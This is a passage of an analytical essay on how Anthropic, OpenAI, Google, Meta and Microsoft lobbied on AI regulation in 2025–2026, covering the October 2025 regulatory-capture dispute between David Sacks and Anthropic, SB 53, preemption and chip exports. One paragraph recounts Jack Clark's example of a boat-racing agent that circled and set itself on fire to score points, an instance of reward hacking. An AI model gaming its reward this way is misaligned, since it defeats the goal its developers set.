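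Microsoft had a similar split. In 2025 its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, told a scientific meeting that officials who talked of "no regulation" would hold the field back. He said that "guidance, regulation, and reliability controls are part of advancing the field", according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Scientist*. Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for the ten-year moratorium at the time. The contrast is easy to overstate, though. The Guardian's *Trump’s plan to ban US states from AI regulation* first ran under a headline in which Horvitz attacked the ban, but three days later the headline said only that regulation "done properly" could help AI progress.

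### Warnings as a business tactic

A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may impress investors and recruits. It may gain more if frightened politicians pass rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In Paris in February 2025, Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Publicity and regulatory capture are separate charges, and only regulatory capture leads to clear predictions about lobbying. A company using fear to shut out competitors should ask for expensive rules with few exemptions.

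Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency came closest to a call for strict rules, although he wanted licensing only for the most capable systems. By 2025 he had stopped asking for the agency but was still warning about superintelligence, which would be odd if the warnings had been a means of getting strict rules.

Some critics add that talk of extinction helps the industry by drawing attention away from harms AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt this complaint as a formal argument so that they could test each step. The critics' first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

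- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and push for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians write proposals about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

For each claimed effect, the philosopher Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it existed, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Spending on generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives already had influence through their wealth and position, and those in the tobacco and energy industries had typically played down the risks of their products. Politicians were also still acting on present harms. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which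 was about catastrophes, but signed bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported", though they allowed that some distraction was possible. The group is not neutral in this debate, because one member, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

The philosophers argue persuasively about distraction, but a company can profit from a warning that distracts nobody. The comparison with tobacco is also weak. Causing cancer didn't make cigarettes more attractive to buyers, whereas a model that could help design a weapon could probably also do valuable biology. The philosophers found only limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. OpenAI's position in November 2025 is some evidence of this, since it wanted few new rules for current systems and kept its gravest warnings for later ones.

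A company that uses fear as publicity runs the risk that people may believe its warnings. The journalist Derek Thompson reminded Clark that American law doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked why it should let them build something Anthropic had compared to one. Clark answered that AI was like a factory producing "cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons all at the same time", and that society had to decide how to govern such factories. His answer was reasonable, but a company that only wanted publicity would presumably prefer not to raise the question.

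### The dispute of October 2025

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, gave at a conference in Berkeley and then published as an essay. Clark said that as a child he used to see frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he turned on the light. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was "deeply afraid".

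Clark spent much of the speech explaining why he felt this way. He argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of knowing that it was an AI tool. He didn't claim it was conscious, and said his fears and policy ideas did not depend on whether it was. He also described an experiment that he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game. It ignored the finish line and drove in circles, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because it scored more points that way. Clark thought that today's language models had the same basic problem and that AI was beginning to help build its own successors.

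Clark's policy requests were mild by comparison. He wanted developers to listen more to the public, including labour groups and religious leaders, and he wanted the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned AI. He did not ask for licensing or a ban. But a suspicious reader might notice his remark that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He expected a crisis and wanted transparency rules in place before it came.

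Clark published the speech on 13 October. The next day, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

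Lee (2025) argued in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, that the administration was singling Anthropic out for its principles. Sacks replied that the company had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". He denied targeting it and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. Others soon joined the argument, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman, an investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his firm had invested in it. Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

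Amodei answered on 21 October without naming Sacks. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them used Claude. Sacks had accused the company of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, and Amodei responded by citing studies of political bias in AI models. He also quoted Vance's statement that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and said it perfectly described Anthropic's view.

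Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described Amodei's statement as damage control that changed none of Anthropic's positions. That seems right, since he praised the administration while repeating his support for SB 53 and his opposition to chip sales to China.

### What the accusation would need to be true

Sacks is right only if Anthropic caused the wave of state laws, those laws harm start-ups, and Anthropic was spreading fear to bring this about.

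Anthropic was probably not "principally responsible" for the states' activity. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring. Anthropic endorsed Wiener's frontier safety bill in California about three months after Clark had criticised New York's RAISE Act. Wiener had been writing such bills since 2024, and Anthropic had asked him to weaken the first one.

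The claim about start-ups is not much stronger, because SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers. Amodei's argument that start-ups are his customers shows that Anthropic wants companies that build products on Claude to do well, but it doesn't apply to start-ups that train competing models. His argument about the exemption was stronger, because the exemption protects both kinds of start-up.

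Clark and Amodei were worrying about misbehaving AI five years before they had a company that could profit from regulation, so they probably did not invent the fear for business reasons. They could still have used a real fear to gain an advantage, and no public document can rule that out. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called the idea that safety talk is only a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

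Sacks, whose post accused only Anthropic, was also using a narrow idea of regulatory capture. Companies can capture regulation by making it too strict for their competitors or too weak to restrain anyone. Gizmodo, which called capture a real concern in AI, gave the example of technology companies that got industry-approved privacy laws through state legislatures in the early 2020s. By that standard, OpenAI's proposal that California accept a signature on the European code as compliance looks more like capture than Anthropic's support for SB 53 does.

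The charge came up again in March 2026, when MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet, relayed Sacks's claim that Anthropic had hired the Biden officials behind a plan to confine AI to a few large companies. Its evidence for such a plan was remarks by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in a 2024 interview. Amodei had already responded to the point about hiring in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic employed people from both parties and had former Trump officials among its advisers.

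By the summer Sacks had a better argument, because Amodei was asking for more. In July Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But he wanted "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" to go through mandatory safety tests, according to Capital Brief. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can filter what users do with it, but one that has released the weights can't stop people from removing the safeguards. Claude might therefore pass a demanding test that an equally capable open model would fail. That would help Anthropic, and it might also be the right result if the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

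The dispute resumed in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but attributed this to the cost of computing. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said a regulator would create long queues for approval and hold America back against China. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

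Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, even if large chains find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so losing even one of them to compliance costs would matter. Sacks's worry about queues is relevant to the agency Amodei now favoured, which could block releases, but it was a poor description of SB 53, which makes nobody wait for approval.

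Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and made business harder. That fits poorly with Sacks's complaint, because warnings with those effects would be an expensive way to market Anthropic. Anthropic could still gain an advantage if its competitors suffered more, but Baker and Sacks offered no evidence of that. Amodei blamed the public's hostility on a lack of trust. He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

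### The predictions and the record

Each cell gives what the explanation would lead us to expect and then how the expectation fared in 2025.

| Explanation | Preemption | State safety bills | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | All want state laws blocked at the lowest price. True of OpenAI and Google; Anthropic wanted binding federal rules in return | Companies support only what they already do. Fits Anthropic; OpenAI did much of it too but did not endorse SB 53 | Each follows its foreign business. Fits all three |
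| Disagreement about China | Those most afraid of China want state laws blocked. Fits OpenAI's arguments, not Anthropic's | The same people oppose state bills. Fits OpenAI, not Anthropic | The same people want the tightest controls. Fits Anthropic; OpenAI only in part |
| Adaptation to government | All back the White House. Fits OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic | All avoid endorsing state laws. Fits OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic | All relax when officials do. Fits Altman, not Anthropic |
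| Warnings as a tactic (capture) | Those who warn want a strict national rule. OpenAI wanted voluntary rules; Anthropic wanted a light rule | Those who warn want costly bills with few exemptions. Anthropic wanted start-ups exempt | Those who warn want competitors held back. Fits Anthropic on China |
| Speaker and lobbyist apart | Google ignores Hassabis's fears; OpenAI and Anthropic follow their leaders' fears. Fits Google and Anthropic, not OpenAI | Same expectation, same result | Google follows its cloud business. Fits, but so does commercial interest |

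Commercial interest best explains why the companies lobbied for different policies. It clearly fails in only one case, Anthropic's refusal to accept preemption without binding federal rules. Anthropic is also the exception to the idea that companies adapted to the government. Something else was influencing it in 2025, and the obvious candidate is Amodei's beliefs. Another candidate is the company's interest in its reputation, since being known for caution may attract nervous business customers and the researchers it most wants to hire.

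Three companies are too few to show which explanation is right. Anthropic differs from the other two in its leader's level of alarm, its age, its reputation and its lack of foreign data centres, any of which could explain its different lobbying. The same president was in office for almost all of 2025, so nobody could see whether a company's position would survive a change of government. Comparing 2025 with 2023 would include a change of president, but OpenAI had also become a much larger business by 2025, and either change could explain a shift in its position. The companies were also watching one another, and Anthropic may have endorsed SB 53 partly because OpenAI and Google hadn't.

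### Meta and Microsoft

Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with Meta and Microsoft, whose leaders warned less about AI's risks, helps a little in testing whether leaders' fears shape lobbying. If they do, OpenAI and Google should have lobbied more like Anthropic than like Meta or Microsoft.

Meta's leaders were openly sceptical. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said in 2024 that present problems deserved full attention and doubted futuristic predictions about AI. Microsoft's public message was mostly about building. At the May 2025 hearing, a senator asked for five words on how the government could help America win the AI race, and Smith began with "more electricians". Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk at the hearing from anyone, including Altman, who, unlike Smith, had signed a statement about extinction.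 In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Smith also agreed with Altman that it was especially important to avoid requiring approval before release.

Several companies took very similar positions on preemption. OpenAI and Google asked for it in March 2025. A group backed by Meta ran advertisements supporting the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and Meta and Microsoft later supported Cruz's framework. The trade association INCOMPAS lobbied for the moratorium on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider noted that none of the four would comment on the lobbying, so it is better evidence of the association's position than of any member's. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic had mentioned preemption in its March submission.

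The companies did not split over chip policy according to how worried their leaders were. Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule, which OpenAI and Google also criticised, and then joined Anthropic in supporting the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft's cloud business and its need for chips explain both positions.

The companies with worried leaders differed from Meta most clearly in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, which covers loss of control, while Meta refused. But Meta's refusal doesn't prove that the others signed out of fear. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open-weight models, and rules about controlling a model after release are harder for such a company to follow.

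In 2025, a legislator who knew what Altman and Hassabis feared could have inferred very little about what OpenAI and Google wanted from Congress. Amodei's fears were a better guide to what Anthropic wanted. Whether his beliefs were the reason can't be tested, because there is no company with Anthropic's business and reputation but a chief executive who thought the danger was exaggerated.
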